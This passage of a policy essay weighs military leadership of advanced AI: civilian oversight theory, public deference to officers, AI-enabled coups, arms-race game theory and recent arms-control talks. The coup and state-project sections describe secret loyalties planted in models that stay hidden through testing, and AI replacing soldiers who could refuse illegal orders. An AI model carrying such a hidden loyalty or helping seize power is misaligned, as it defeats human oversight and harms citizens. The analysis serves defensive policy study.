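Civilians can raise the chance of detection by ordering audits and holding hearings, which Feaver calls police patrols. They can also rely on fire alarms, his term for outsiders, such as journalists and think tanks, who watch the military for their own reasons. Police patrols are more burdensome, and Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, which summarises the theory, notes that civilians tend to monitor less intrusively as the burden grows.

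Classification would prevent most outsiders from alerting civilian leaders to problems, because reporters cannot question test results that no outsider has seen. AI companies would still have some of the evidence, since they test their own models. A company would complain if a military overseer blocked its product without good reason, but it would have no motive to complain if the overseer approved a dangerous one. Civilian leaders who relied on companies would therefore not find out when an overseer was too lenient.

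Technology could also help civilians oversee the military. In *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, Coletta and Feaver (2006) examined new tools that let a president watch operations more closely. An AI system can record every instruction it receives, which would give auditors a fuller record than they could get from a human staff. But Coletta and Feaver expected officers who felt they were losing autonomy to bargain harder over how much the president would commit to a crisis. The records would also be of little use if everyone who could interpret them worked for the military.

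### The price of overruling a trusted military

In April 1951 President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who had publicly challenged his policy in the Korean War. About two-thirds of Americans disapproved, and crowds welcomed MacArthur home. In 1993 President Bill Clinton retreated from a promise to let gay people serve openly after General Colin Powell, the popular chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, resisted it. Powell kept his post. Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, treat both as clear cases of insubordination and use them to work out when civilians punish it. Two cases are too few to test the explanation they suggest, but they do show that a popular officer's defiance can go unpunished and that a president who punishes it may face strong public disapproval.

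According to Saideman, Feaver found in survey research that politicians suffer politically for going against military advice, and that the public blames civilians more than the military when things go wrong. Saideman concludes that this limits how far anyone holds the military accountable. A president who overruled officers on the release of an AI model would know that the public would blame him for any disaster.

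Politicians often defer to the military even when they have other advice. *Principals with Agency* (Friend and Weiner, 2022) compares three areas of US policy. On special operations forces, the military had nearly all the relevant knowledge, and presidents Ronald Reagan and George W. Bush adopted its preferences. On cyber operations, successive administrations could also consult experts elsewhere in government and in private companies, but they still moved from defence to offence, as the military wished. On nuclear weapons, Barack Obama wanted to reduce their role and heard many competing arguments during three policy reviews, but the outcome was again the one the military favoured.

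Friend and Weiner conclude that civilians choose to defer to the military, most likely for political reasons, because opposing military advice is risky and agreeing with it protects them from blame. Their cases show that a shortage of other advice can't fully explain this deference, but they don't prove that the reason was political. A president may also change his mind because officers have the better argument, and that isn't a failure of civilian control. Still, the cyber case resembles AI because much of the expertise was in private hands, and it suggests that giving civilians their own experts would not be enough to make them use their authority.

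*Listening to the Generals* (Golby, Dropp and Feaver, 2013) measured how much officers' opinions sway the public, using an internet survey experiment with 5,500 Americans in the summer of 2012. Respondents judged whether the United States should use force in various real and hypothetical situations. Some first learned that military leaders favoured using force, some learned that they opposed it, and the rest heard nothing about the military's view (Brookings, *Which Military Opinions to Listen To*). Military opposition lowered public support for using force by 7 percentage points, and military approval raised it by 3 (CNAS, *Public Endorsements by Senior Military Influence American Attitudes*, 2013). Republicans responded the most.

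Golby, Feaver and Dropp (2018) found the same pattern in a larger series of experiments with nearly 12,000 interviews, reported in *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force*. Officers' views influenced public opinion mainly by changing whether people thought a mission was legitimate, and less by changing whether they expected it to succeed. People seem to treat a general's approval as a kind of permission as well as a forecast of success.

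These effects are small. Seven points could turn a narrow majority against a president, but they would not rescue an unpopular policy or sink a popular one. Endorsements of candidates have even less effect, and *Military Campaigns* (Golby, Dropp and Feaver, 2012) found that they matter only in a close race. Officers also might not sway opinion on AI as they do on war, given that most Americans in ITIF's poll sided with a company against the Pentagon. But politicians may overestimate the military's influence, as Friend and Weiner note, and a president who wrongly fears a general's popularity will be just as slow to punish the general as one whose fear is justified.

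### How far the public would defer

Many Americans do not share the scholars' belief in civilian control. In 1998 and 1999, 53 per cent agreed that high-ranking civilians rather than officers should have the final say on whether to use force. When Krebs and Ralston (2021) put the same statement to 913 Americans in June 2021 for *More Deferential but Also More Political*, only 43 per cent agreed. Strong agreement had fallen from about 30 per cent in both parties to 24 per cent among Democrats and 15 per cent among Republicans. Krebs and Ralston suspect that civilians took the blame for two decades of disappointing wars, and that politicians' constant praise of soldiers taught people to trust officers' judgement over civilian leaders'.

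In a June 2019 online survey of 1,921 Americans, nearly 40 per cent thought that the president should approve a mission that senior officers supported even if he didn't consider it worthwhile. Just over half thought that he should reject a mission that officers opposed even if he considered it worthwhile. These respondents wanted the president to go well beyond listening to officers and follow their judgement instead of his own.

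The main reason for this deference was Trump, then in his first term, rather than confidence in the military. Among people who greatly distrusted the military, 47 per cent were willing to let officers push a mission through, compared with 38 per cent of those who greatly trusted it. Democrats had less confidence in the military but hoped it would restrain Trump, while Republicans wanted him free to act. In 2013, with Obama in office, 34 per cent of Republicans and 9 per cent of Democrats said that a wartime president should basically follow the generals' advice. By 2019, the figures were 11 per cent for Republicans and 28 per cent for Democrats. Once the researchers controlled for party, opinion of Trump and other characteristics, trust in the military was associated with slightly more deference.

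Some of the people most willing to let generals decide may have little confidence in them but like the president even less, so willingness to give the military authority may be a poor measure of trust in it. If officers oversaw AI, public support for them might come from whichever party was out of power and disappear when that party won an election.

The same respondents also favoured close civilian supervision of the military on most subjects. On the use of forces on the battlefield, 44 per cent wanted more intense and frequent oversight and 36 per cent wanted less. These respondents may expect civilians to check that officers behave well without overriding their decisions. That would leave civilians little room to make their own decisions, including mistaken ones.

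Americans' trust in soldiers extends to elected office, where it is much less of a threat to civilian control. *Majorities Across Parties Trust Veterans as Elected Leaders* (Maese, 2026) reports a web survey conducted in June 2026 by Gallup and With Honor, a group that promotes veterans in politics. Seventy-seven per cent of Americans would trust a person with military experience to perform well in elected office, though only 20 per cent would do so a great deal and 57 per cent a fair amount. The combined share was 92 per cent among people aged 65 and over and 58 per cent among those under 30. More than half thought military service makes someone better prepared for office, while 37 per cent thought it makes no difference.

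A veteran in Congress has left the chain of command and must win elections to stay in office. The survey is evidence that people respect military experience in a civilian politician, but it doesn't support giving power to a serving general.

### Officers who become independent

In an established democracy, the first danger of military leadership of AI is more likely to be a loss of civilian control over decisions than a coup. Kohn's test of civilian control is whether civilians can "frame the alternatives and define the discussion, as well as make the final choice". A military overseer of AI could fail that test while obeying every order, because its officers would design the tests of AI systems, hold the results and tell the president which options were safe. The president would still make the final choice, but only from the options the officers presented.

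If the Pentagon built and owned the most capable AI, the rest of the government would probably want to use it to analyse budgets, threats and weapons programmes. Civilians would then be checking the military's advice with the military's own tools. Settings that reflected the military's view of the world, such as which threats a system treated as urgent, could bias those checks even if no officer tampered with the tools.

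Feaver's theory does not cover countries where coups are a real threat. It applies only where the armed forces accept that civilians may punish them, because a threat of punishment means little to officers who can arrest the minister making it. *Agency Theory* is more hopeful, and suggests that regional organisations could do some of the punishing. But in its own example, the African Union excluded Mauritania after a coup in 2005, and this did not reverse the coup. ACOUP's *Collections* (2025), an essay on a history blog, argues more generally that laws can restrain armed people only as far as they collectively agree to be restrained. Giving control of advanced AI to an army that might stage a coup would make it more powerful without making anyone better able to restrain it.

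### Leaders who no longer need soldiers' cooperation

The second danger is that the armed forces obey too well. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The army's special warfare commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the lawmakers out, but the commander did not do it. Many soldiers moved slowly or avoided using force, and within about three hours of the declaration 190 lawmakers had voted unanimously to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the resistance of citizens and the half-hearted conduct of soldiers and police.

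Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove the protection that comes from needing other people's cooperation to seize or keep power. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers to carry out orders, officials to run the state and experts to plan, and any of them can refuse, leak or delay. If AI systems could do enough of this work, a small group would need fewer people to cooperate, and refusal would be much less effective.

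They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly insist on military and government systems that obey him personally. Someone with access to a system's training could give it a secret loyalty that would stay hidden through testing and affect its behavior only when it mattered. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning strategy or breaking into computer networks, and use it before others understood what it could do. The people involved might be politicians, officers or the heads of AI companies.

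The more people an illegal order needs, the less likely it is to be carried out. Suppose that an order needs ten commanders, each with an 80 per cent chance of obeying, and that each decides independently. The chance that all ten obey is about 11 per cent (0.8^10). Real commanders influence one another, so the true figure would be higher. But ten thousand copies of the same AI model are likely to respond to the same order in much the same way, so a force could grow by adding copies without making refusal much more likely.

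A force with fewer soldiers might also face less public opposition. Research has found that American support for a military operation depends partly on whether people believe the soldiers want to go. *Do Soldiers Get a Say?*, by Krebs, Ralston and colleagues, set out to test that finding in four democracies. One reason soldiers' wishes matter to the public is empathy, which few people are likely to feel for a fleet of drones.

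The argument is a forecast about systems that do not fully exist yet. At the end of 2026, no government could hold a large city with machines alone, and people still had to repair, fuel and guard existing machines. But a leader would only have to replace enough soldiers that those who refused orders could no longer stop him. AI may take over surveillance, hacking and office work well before it can patrol a street, which would help anyone who wants to find opponents or run a ministry after its staff have walked out.

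Military leadership would make some of these conditions more likely. A single classified programme would put the best AI under one chain of command, with the president at the top. If the military also licensed everyone else's models, it could keep comparable systems from courts, state governments and the opposition. Civilian control in the usual sense offers no protection when the threat is the president, the civilian who commands the military.

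### Law, ethics and the companies

Defenders of military leadership can reply that soldiers already have a legal duty to refuse plainly illegal orders. In its course material, the National Defense University reminds senior American officers that their oath is to the Constitution and, unlike the enlisted oath, does not mention obeying orders. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 also forbids using the armed forces to enforce civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress allows it.

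These duties are real but limited. According to the same course material for officers, the president's position as commander-in-chief carries a presumption that everyone below him will obey. The Insurrection Act, the main exception to the 1878 law, lets a president use troops against rebellion and largely lets him judge whether one exists. Officers who are unsure whether an order is legal ask military lawyers, and in February 2025 Hegseth dismissed senior lawyers of the armed services, saying he did not want them to be roadblocks to the president's orders. Above all, the duty to refuse applies to people, so it has no effect when software carries out an order unless someone has built that duty into the software.

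The appeal to professional ethics has better evidence behind it. In surveys from 1998 and 1999, only 8 per cent of American officers thought that the military should have the final say on using force, compared with 44 per cent of civilians. In Feaver's model, officers' commitment to civilian control reduces what they would gain by disobeying. The surveys are strong evidence against the fear that generals want to rule, at least in the United States at that time. They are less reassuring about the second danger, because a lawless president would exploit officers' habit of obeying civilians. Professional ethics would protect the public from such a president only if officers put the Constitution before obedience.

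The third reply is that AI companies are less accountable to the public than the military is. *AI-Enabled Coups* supports part of this reply, since it treats company leaders as possible usurpers, and a secret loyalty would be easiest to plant in the lab where engineers train the model. But companies have rivals, their staff can resign in protest, and they don't command troops. Handing their models to the military would replace one concentration of power with a larger one, because the same organisation would hold both the weapons and the AI. Companies' weak accountability is a good argument for public oversight, which a civilian body could provide.

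### Safeguards against independent officers

To keep officers answerable, safeguards have to raise the chance that civilians discover disobedience or the chance that they punish it. With the payoffs used earlier, raising the chance of detection from 0.2 to 0.7 would deter officers as long as politicians punished at least 36 per cent of the disobedience they found. Congress could bring detection closer to that level by giving its own technical staff security clearances, letting them rerun the military's tests, and requiring complete records of how officers reached each decision. Tests by a civilian agency would also make detection more likely, provided that the agency did not rely on the military for funding or access to models.

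Making punishment more likely is harder, because the obstacle is political. One approach is to make consequences automatic. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund armies for more than two years at a time. A law could likewise end the military's authority over AI after two years unless Congress renewed it, and suspend that authority if auditors could not get the records they needed. Legislators could then let the authority lapse without having to attack a popular general. The law would fail if Congress renewed the authority out of habit. Friend and Weiner describe how Congress asks the armed services each year what they want beyond the president's budget, which suggests that it might.

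Golby and colleagues oppose silencing officers, because officers who fear publicity may be less candid in private. They recommend more congressional oversight and public testimony, so that the public hears careful advice instead of leaks. On AI, officers could testify publicly about the kinds of danger they had found and keep the technical details for closed sessions. Feaver told Duke Today that the real problem is Americans' low esteem for civilian institutions, and that knocking the military "down a peg or two" would not solve it. If he is right, a competent civilian AI agency with a good public record would do more for civilian control than any rule about generals. But the military already has the advantage in prestige, and building that record would take years.

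The Australian Army Research Centre says that the public should scrutinise both the military and the civilians who oversee it, but concedes that few people anywhere have the time. Most people would depend on journalists and legislators to tell them when something had gone wrong.

### Safeguards against misuse by elected leaders

Congressional audits of officers would do little to stop a president who gives illegal orders himself. Safeguards against him would have to recreate his former dependence on many soldiers and officials who could refuse to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose rules barring AI systems from helping anyone seize power and requiring government AI systems to obey the law. They want outside experts to check AI systems for secret loyalties, and they want several institutions, rather than one small group, to have access to the most capable models and to know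 how the government is using them.

Requiring military AI to refuse illegal orders is the most direct way to replace the check provided by soldiers who are reluctant to carry them out. It also raises the question of who decides what a system may refuse, which is behind the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. If the president decides instead of the supplier, he can remove the refusals meant to restrain him. Congress could write the most important ones into law, such as refusing to help detain legislators or block an election, and have an independent body confirm that every system includes them before the military uses it. The list would need to be short, because a system that could refuse any order for being unwise would undermine civilian control, as a general who did the same would.

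Other safeguards would keep people where their ability to refuse orders matters most. Any use of AI against people inside the country could require the consent of several officials who do not owe their jobs to the same person. The military could also keep human units for domestic operations even after machines became cheaper. Buying AI models from several suppliers, as NSPM-11 already requires for other reasons, would make it harder for one hidden loyalty to affect the whole force, provided the models did not share the flaw.

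These measures would have to work against a president who wanted to remove them. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons the law required. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. Auditors of military AI would need stronger protection, including a right to report directly to Congress and the courts. They would also have to inspect systems before the armed forces relied on them, because after a seizure of power there might be no independent court left to hear their complaints.

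## What military leadership of AI would do to relations between states

Premise 6 also claims that military leadership of AI is compatible with peace. Public trust does little to support this claim, because people trust their own armed forces and fear those of rival countries. High confidence at home can make a military programme popular without giving foreigners any reason to feel safe from it. An American who is glad to see the Pentagon in charge of the most capable AI is unlikely to want the People's Liberation Army in that position, and Chinese citizens presumably have the opposite preference.

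In *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, Vigers and Lall report a Gallup survey in which 87 per cent of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within two decades, and 43 per cent thought it very likely. Fear of a rival also changed opinion on autonomous weapons. When Gallup asked whether the United States should develop autonomous weapons that use AI, 39 per cent were in favour and 48 per cent against. When it asked people to suppose that other countries had developed them first, 53 per cent were in favour and 32 per cent against.

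Europeans seem to react similarly. Jungherr and colleagues found that those who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI. Neither survey directly measured confidence in foreign armies. But if Russians and Chinese respond to American weapons the way Americans say they would respond to foreign ones, each public's fear will make it easier for its government to start a programme that frightens the others.

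### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, a state that arms only to protect itself alarms other states, which cannot be sure of its reasons and arm too. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the severity of the problem depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Fortifications, for example, are reassuring because they cannot be used to invade a neighbour.

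| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **States cannot tell offence from defence** | Most dangerous: every precaution looks like a threat, and striking first pays | States alarm each other, but can be safe without overpowering their rivals |
| **States can tell offence from defence** | Aggression pays, but peaceful states can show their intentions and get warning of others' | Safest |

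Defensive AI is very hard to tell from offensive AI. A model that helps engineers find and repair flaws in their own country's software can find the same flaws in a rival's. Governments also cannot easily measure each other's strength in AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI as they would planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. Two governments may therefore disagree about which is ahead, and both may go to war expecting to win.

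Experts disagree about whether AI favours attack. Rendall and colleagues cite fears that AI could help invent biological weapons, find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a leak-proof missile defence. The last two could leave a nuclear power unable to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could thwart such plans even if a superintelligence devised them. Even if he is right, a government that wrongly believed it was about to lose its deterrent might be quick to fire in a crisis.

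Military command would remove some of the evidence that rivals could use to judge what an AI programme is for. A commercial model has customers and published test results, and foreign experts can often find a way to try it. Outsiders can see little of a classified programme except its budget and large buildings, and they know that the people in charge of it prepare for war. The change might be smaller than it looks, though, because Chinese planners know that the Pentagon already buys from American AI companies, and military-civil fusion already leads many American officials to suspect Chinese companies of supplying the People's Liberation Army.

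### A game of restraint and racing

A simple game shows how a small loss of trust can start a race. Two states each choose between restraint and racing to build the most powerful AI. If both show restraint, each gets 4, which is the best outcome for both. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0, so restraint is risky for a state that can't be sure its rival will also show it.

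Let *p* be the chance that the rival restrains itself. The expected payoffs are:

restraint: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*

racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Restraint is the better choice only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so *p* must be above two thirds. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 75 per cent chance that the United States will hold back, then lower their estimate to 60 per cent when Washington puts its AI programme under military command.

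| Chance that the rival shows restraint | Expected payoff from restraint | Expected payoff from racing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3.00 | 2.75 | Restraint |
| 0.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 | No difference |
| 0.60 | 2.40 | 2.60 | Racing |

China now does better by racing, even though its aims have not changed and the American programme may be purely defensive. Once American officials see China racing, they have good reason to race too. Each country then gets a payoff of 2 instead of 4.

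The threshold depends on the payoffs. If strong cyber defences gave a restrained state 1 instead of 0 when its rival raced, restraint would be the better choice whenever *p* was above one half, so a fall to 0.6 would not start a race. The threshold would also be one half if each state got 1 instead of 2 when both raced, perhaps because hurried developers were more likely to lose control of their systems. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

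Trust would not help if racing against a restrained rival were instead worth 5. Winning would then be better than mutual restraint, and each state would race however much it trusted the other, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Much of the argument about AI races is over whether winning is worth closer to 3 or to 5.

The numbers are invented, including the fall from 0.75 to 0.6, and nobody has measured how much military command would change a rival's expectations. The game has only two players, who choose once and cannot choose partial restraint. Real governments act gradually, watch each other and can respond to a breach, which makes cooperation easier unless one breach can give a permanent lead. The model also leaves out companies, which could keep racing one another even if their government wanted restraint.

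### Whether armed forces prefer to attack

Three political scientists argued in 1984 that armed forces generally prefer offensive plans. If they were right, a rival would have more reason to lower its estimate. Barry Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, reasoned that an attacking army can follow its own plan instead of reacting to the enemy's, and that offensive plans help it justify a larger budget and more independence from civilians. Jack Snyder, in *The Ideology of the Offensive*, partly blamed the interests and habits of general staffs for the disastrous French, German and Russian offensives of 1914.

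Stephen Van Evera argues in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* that commanders who believe in striking first have to hide their plans, because surprise is much of the advantage. Germany's plan in 1914 depended on seizing the Belgian city of Liège almost as soon as mobilisation began. The general staff apparently did not tell the chancellor this until the last days of July, so he had been conducting diplomacy without knowing how little time the plan left for it. A military AI programme that also favoured striking first would concentrate on hacking and weapons, and might hide its progress from its own country's diplomats.

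Critics have found too many exceptions for this to be a law. Scott Sagan argued in *1914 Revisited* (1986) that governments had sound political reasons for offensive plans. Russia, for instance, had to threaten Germany from the east if it wanted its French ally to survive. Elizabeth Kier's *Imagining War* (1997) describes how, after French politicians cut conscription to one year in 1928, army officers who believed that short-service soldiers could not carry out an offensive chose to defend a fortified line instead. Posen himself found that civilians step in when danger grows, as British ministers did in the late 1930s when they made the Royal Air Force spend more on fighters and less on bombers.

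Officers are not always keener on war than civilians. Richard Betts studied American decisions to use force in *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977) and found that military advisers were about as cautious as civilian ones about intervening, but wanted to use more force once the country was committed. Military command of AI would therefore not necessarily lead to an aggressive programme. But a foreign government would have to plan without knowing whether the programme was aggressive, and the Pentagon's stated preference for speed over perfect alignment would not reassure it.

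### The dispute over state AI projects

The American proposals for a state AI project assume that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the others. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that assumption for the sake of argument and try to show that, if it is true, racing to build superintelligence is a mistake.

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing to build superintelligence makes sense only under certain conditions. Superintelligence would have to bring a sudden leap in military power, since rivals could keep up with a gradual increase, and it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. Governments would also have to understand this and care most about their own survival. But a government that understood this would see a rival's project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, using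 cyber, conventional or even small nuclear weapons, in the hope of keeping the war limited. According to Katzke and Futerman, a state could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not grasp what was at stake, did not know about the project, or thought they could win the race themselves.

A state that escaped war would still have to keep control of the superintelligence. If the system could defeat the armed forces of a great power, it could also defeat those of the country that built it. Any people who did keep control of it would have enough power to end democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to. They call this a trust dilemma, and it has the same structure as the game above.

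Fearon disputes the premise, arguing that nuclear deterrence would survive. If he is right, a rival has much less reason to attack a superintelligence project, but the winner of a race would also gain less, so his argument does not help the advocates of racing. Rendall and colleagues cite another sceptic, Sarah Kreps, who has argued that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable.

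Leopold Aschenbrenner, the best-known advocate of a government project, had earlier questioned whether restraint could last. He thought a country could break an agreement too easily, because a brief burst of rapid AI progress might put it decisively ahead. In the game, the country that cheats gets a payoff of 5. The argument about democracy also has a weakness, since a ruler who wanted unlimited power at home would count that power as a benefit of winning.

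Much therefore depends on whether states could detect cheating. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. American AI does not fit that description at the end of 2026, since the companies closest to superintelligence also sell models to the public. A military project on its own sites would fit it better and might be easier to find by satellite. But inspectors would have to enter a secret base to learn what its computers were doing, and the project would be a more obvious target.

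*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, also warns against a bid for dominance. It predicts that states will hold one another back through "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, a term modelled on the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one country came close to building a superintelligence that could dominate the others, the others would disrupt the project by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. Because every government would expect this, none would try to gain such dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe MAIM as a situation that may soon exist, suggest ways to keep it stable, and deny that they are urging anyone to attack.

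Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, object that deterrence of this kind risks military escalation and depends on AI projects being easy to sabotage. If developers made their systems very resistant to cyberattack and infiltration, rivals could threaten them only with missile strikes. Another problem for MAIM is that it is hard to measure how powerful an AI system is. Everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion, but intelligence officers would have to guess when a rival's model was about to become too powerful. A state might therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

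This objection applies even to the military's least controversial role in AI, guarding laboratories. Under MAIM, better protection of American laboratories would take away a rival's covert options and leave it to choose between accepting American dominance and using bombs. Governments could reduce that danger by agreeing on some form of inspection before they fully secured their laboratories.

### Armed forces that have made war less likely

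The Cold War supports the case for military leadership better than these arguments do. American and Soviet forces spent four decades preparing to destroy each other but never fought a direct war. Many historians partly credit nuclear deterrence, which relied on the armed forces to keep weapons that could survive an attack and to fire them only when ordered.

Officers also ran some of the arrangements that reduced the danger of accidents. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In 1963 the two governments set up a direct teleprinter link, and military staff operated the American end from the Pentagon.

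The American and Soviet navies later made their own agreement. In May 1967 Soviet warships scraped against the American destroyer *Walker* in the Sea of Japan on two successive days, and the two navies' crews regularly harassed each other. The US navy secretary and the commander of the Soviet navy signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in 1972. It forbade ships to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at one another. Officers met every year to review complaints. Serious incidents became rarer, and the meetings continued through most of the worst periods of the 1980s. Professional sailors understood the risks better than most diplomats did, and neither navy wanted to lose a ship by mistake.

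In a newer example, which concerns AI, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 on the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Politicians made the statement, but it concerns the conduct of their armed forces, which will have to carry it out.

An advocate could add that a government can promise to restrain only the AI it controls. As long as private companies build the leading models, a president who promises Beijing restraint depends on those companies to keep a promise they didn't make. Under military leadership, a general could order a halt, and foreign governments would know whom to call. This is an advantage over leaving AI to the market, but a civilian agency with legal power over the companies could offer the same assurance, and foreign inspectors would probably find it easier to visit a civilian site than a military one.

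The Cold War agreements also governed only how armed forces behaved with weapons they already had. The navies could write rules for ships because each could see what the other's ships were doing. The agreements are good evidence that officers should help negotiate rules for military AI, but they provide much less evidence about whether a military should build the most powerful AI or decide who else may have it.

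### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States tried to negotiate international control of atomic energy while it was still the only country with atomic weapons. A group of advisers under David Lilienthal, a civilian who ran a government power company, had noticed the problem that Jervis would later describe. The same uranium and the same plants could serve power stations or bombs, so inspectors could not judge a country's intentions from what they saw. The group proposed that an international authority own the mines and run the dangerous plants. Any such plant that a country built for itself would then be proof of a violation, whatever the government said it was for.

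The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June. He added swift punishment for violators, which no great power would be able to veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy the bombs first and agree on controls afterwards. Each side was asking the other to risk being the one that held back in a race. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

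The plan's failure casts some doubt on the claim that military command is what frightens rivals. Civilians wrote and negotiated it, and that same summer Truman signed the law that moved the American nuclear programme from the Army to a civilian commission. Neither fact seems to have swayed the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, who in August 1945 had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb. Many historians doubt that he would have accepted any offer. A government that hostile may care little which American department is in charge.

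But the Soviet Union never got to observe a restrained programme under civilian control. When Baruch spoke, the US Army still ran the bomb plants, and production continued. On 1 July, 17 days after his speech, an Army and Navy task force exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll. The case suggests that a change of command will not win over a determined rival, and that what a country does with a technology matters more than who runs it. It does not show how a less certain rival, with an estimate close to two thirds, would react.

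Lilienthal's idea may be the part of the plan most useful for AI. States that cannot tell a peaceful training run from a military one could agree to ban the largest runs outside a jointly supervised site. Many Americans in RAND's 2025 survey already preferred to have some kind of partnership run advanced AI, including a multinational one.

### Talks in late 2026

Governments have started to discuss military AI, but no agreement yet requires a state to prove that it is complying. In November 2026, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and the members agreed only to "elaborate, by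 consensus, an instrument".

CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Experts will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the text should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). Most countries want to go further, and 163 have supported a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Two of the countries with the most powerful armed forces were thus among the main obstacles to binding rules for the kind of military AI that the public likes least.

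The United States and China have made more progress with each other, agreeing at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials saw the talks as a way to learn about China's advances and weaknesses. When Xi visited the White House in September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and to open a channel for reporting incidents. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) notes that neither arrangement includes verification or enforcement, and therefore compares them with the voluntary confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which made accidents less likely without limiting anyone's weapons.

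Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. The 2024 statement covered one recognisable decision, the use of a nuclear weapon. "Major" could exclude a small drone strike, and a person could be "involved" by approving an operation without seeing any of its targets. Most Americans want a stricter rule that requires a human decision every time a weapon kills.

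Bessent also unintentionally illustrated the security dilemma. He said American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which attackers were using to break into computer systems. Chinese officials could say the same about American models. That week the Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips.

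Civilians led this diplomacy. Before the September summit, Bessent discussed the incident channel with He Lifeng, China's vice-premier for economic affairs. If either country put its most capable AI under military command, defence officials would have to take over much of the discussion. China has been quick to cut off military talks when relations are bad. It cancelled several in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and did not agree to restore them until November 2023. While those talks were suspended, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen met her Chinese counterpart in Zurich. Weeks later, in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.
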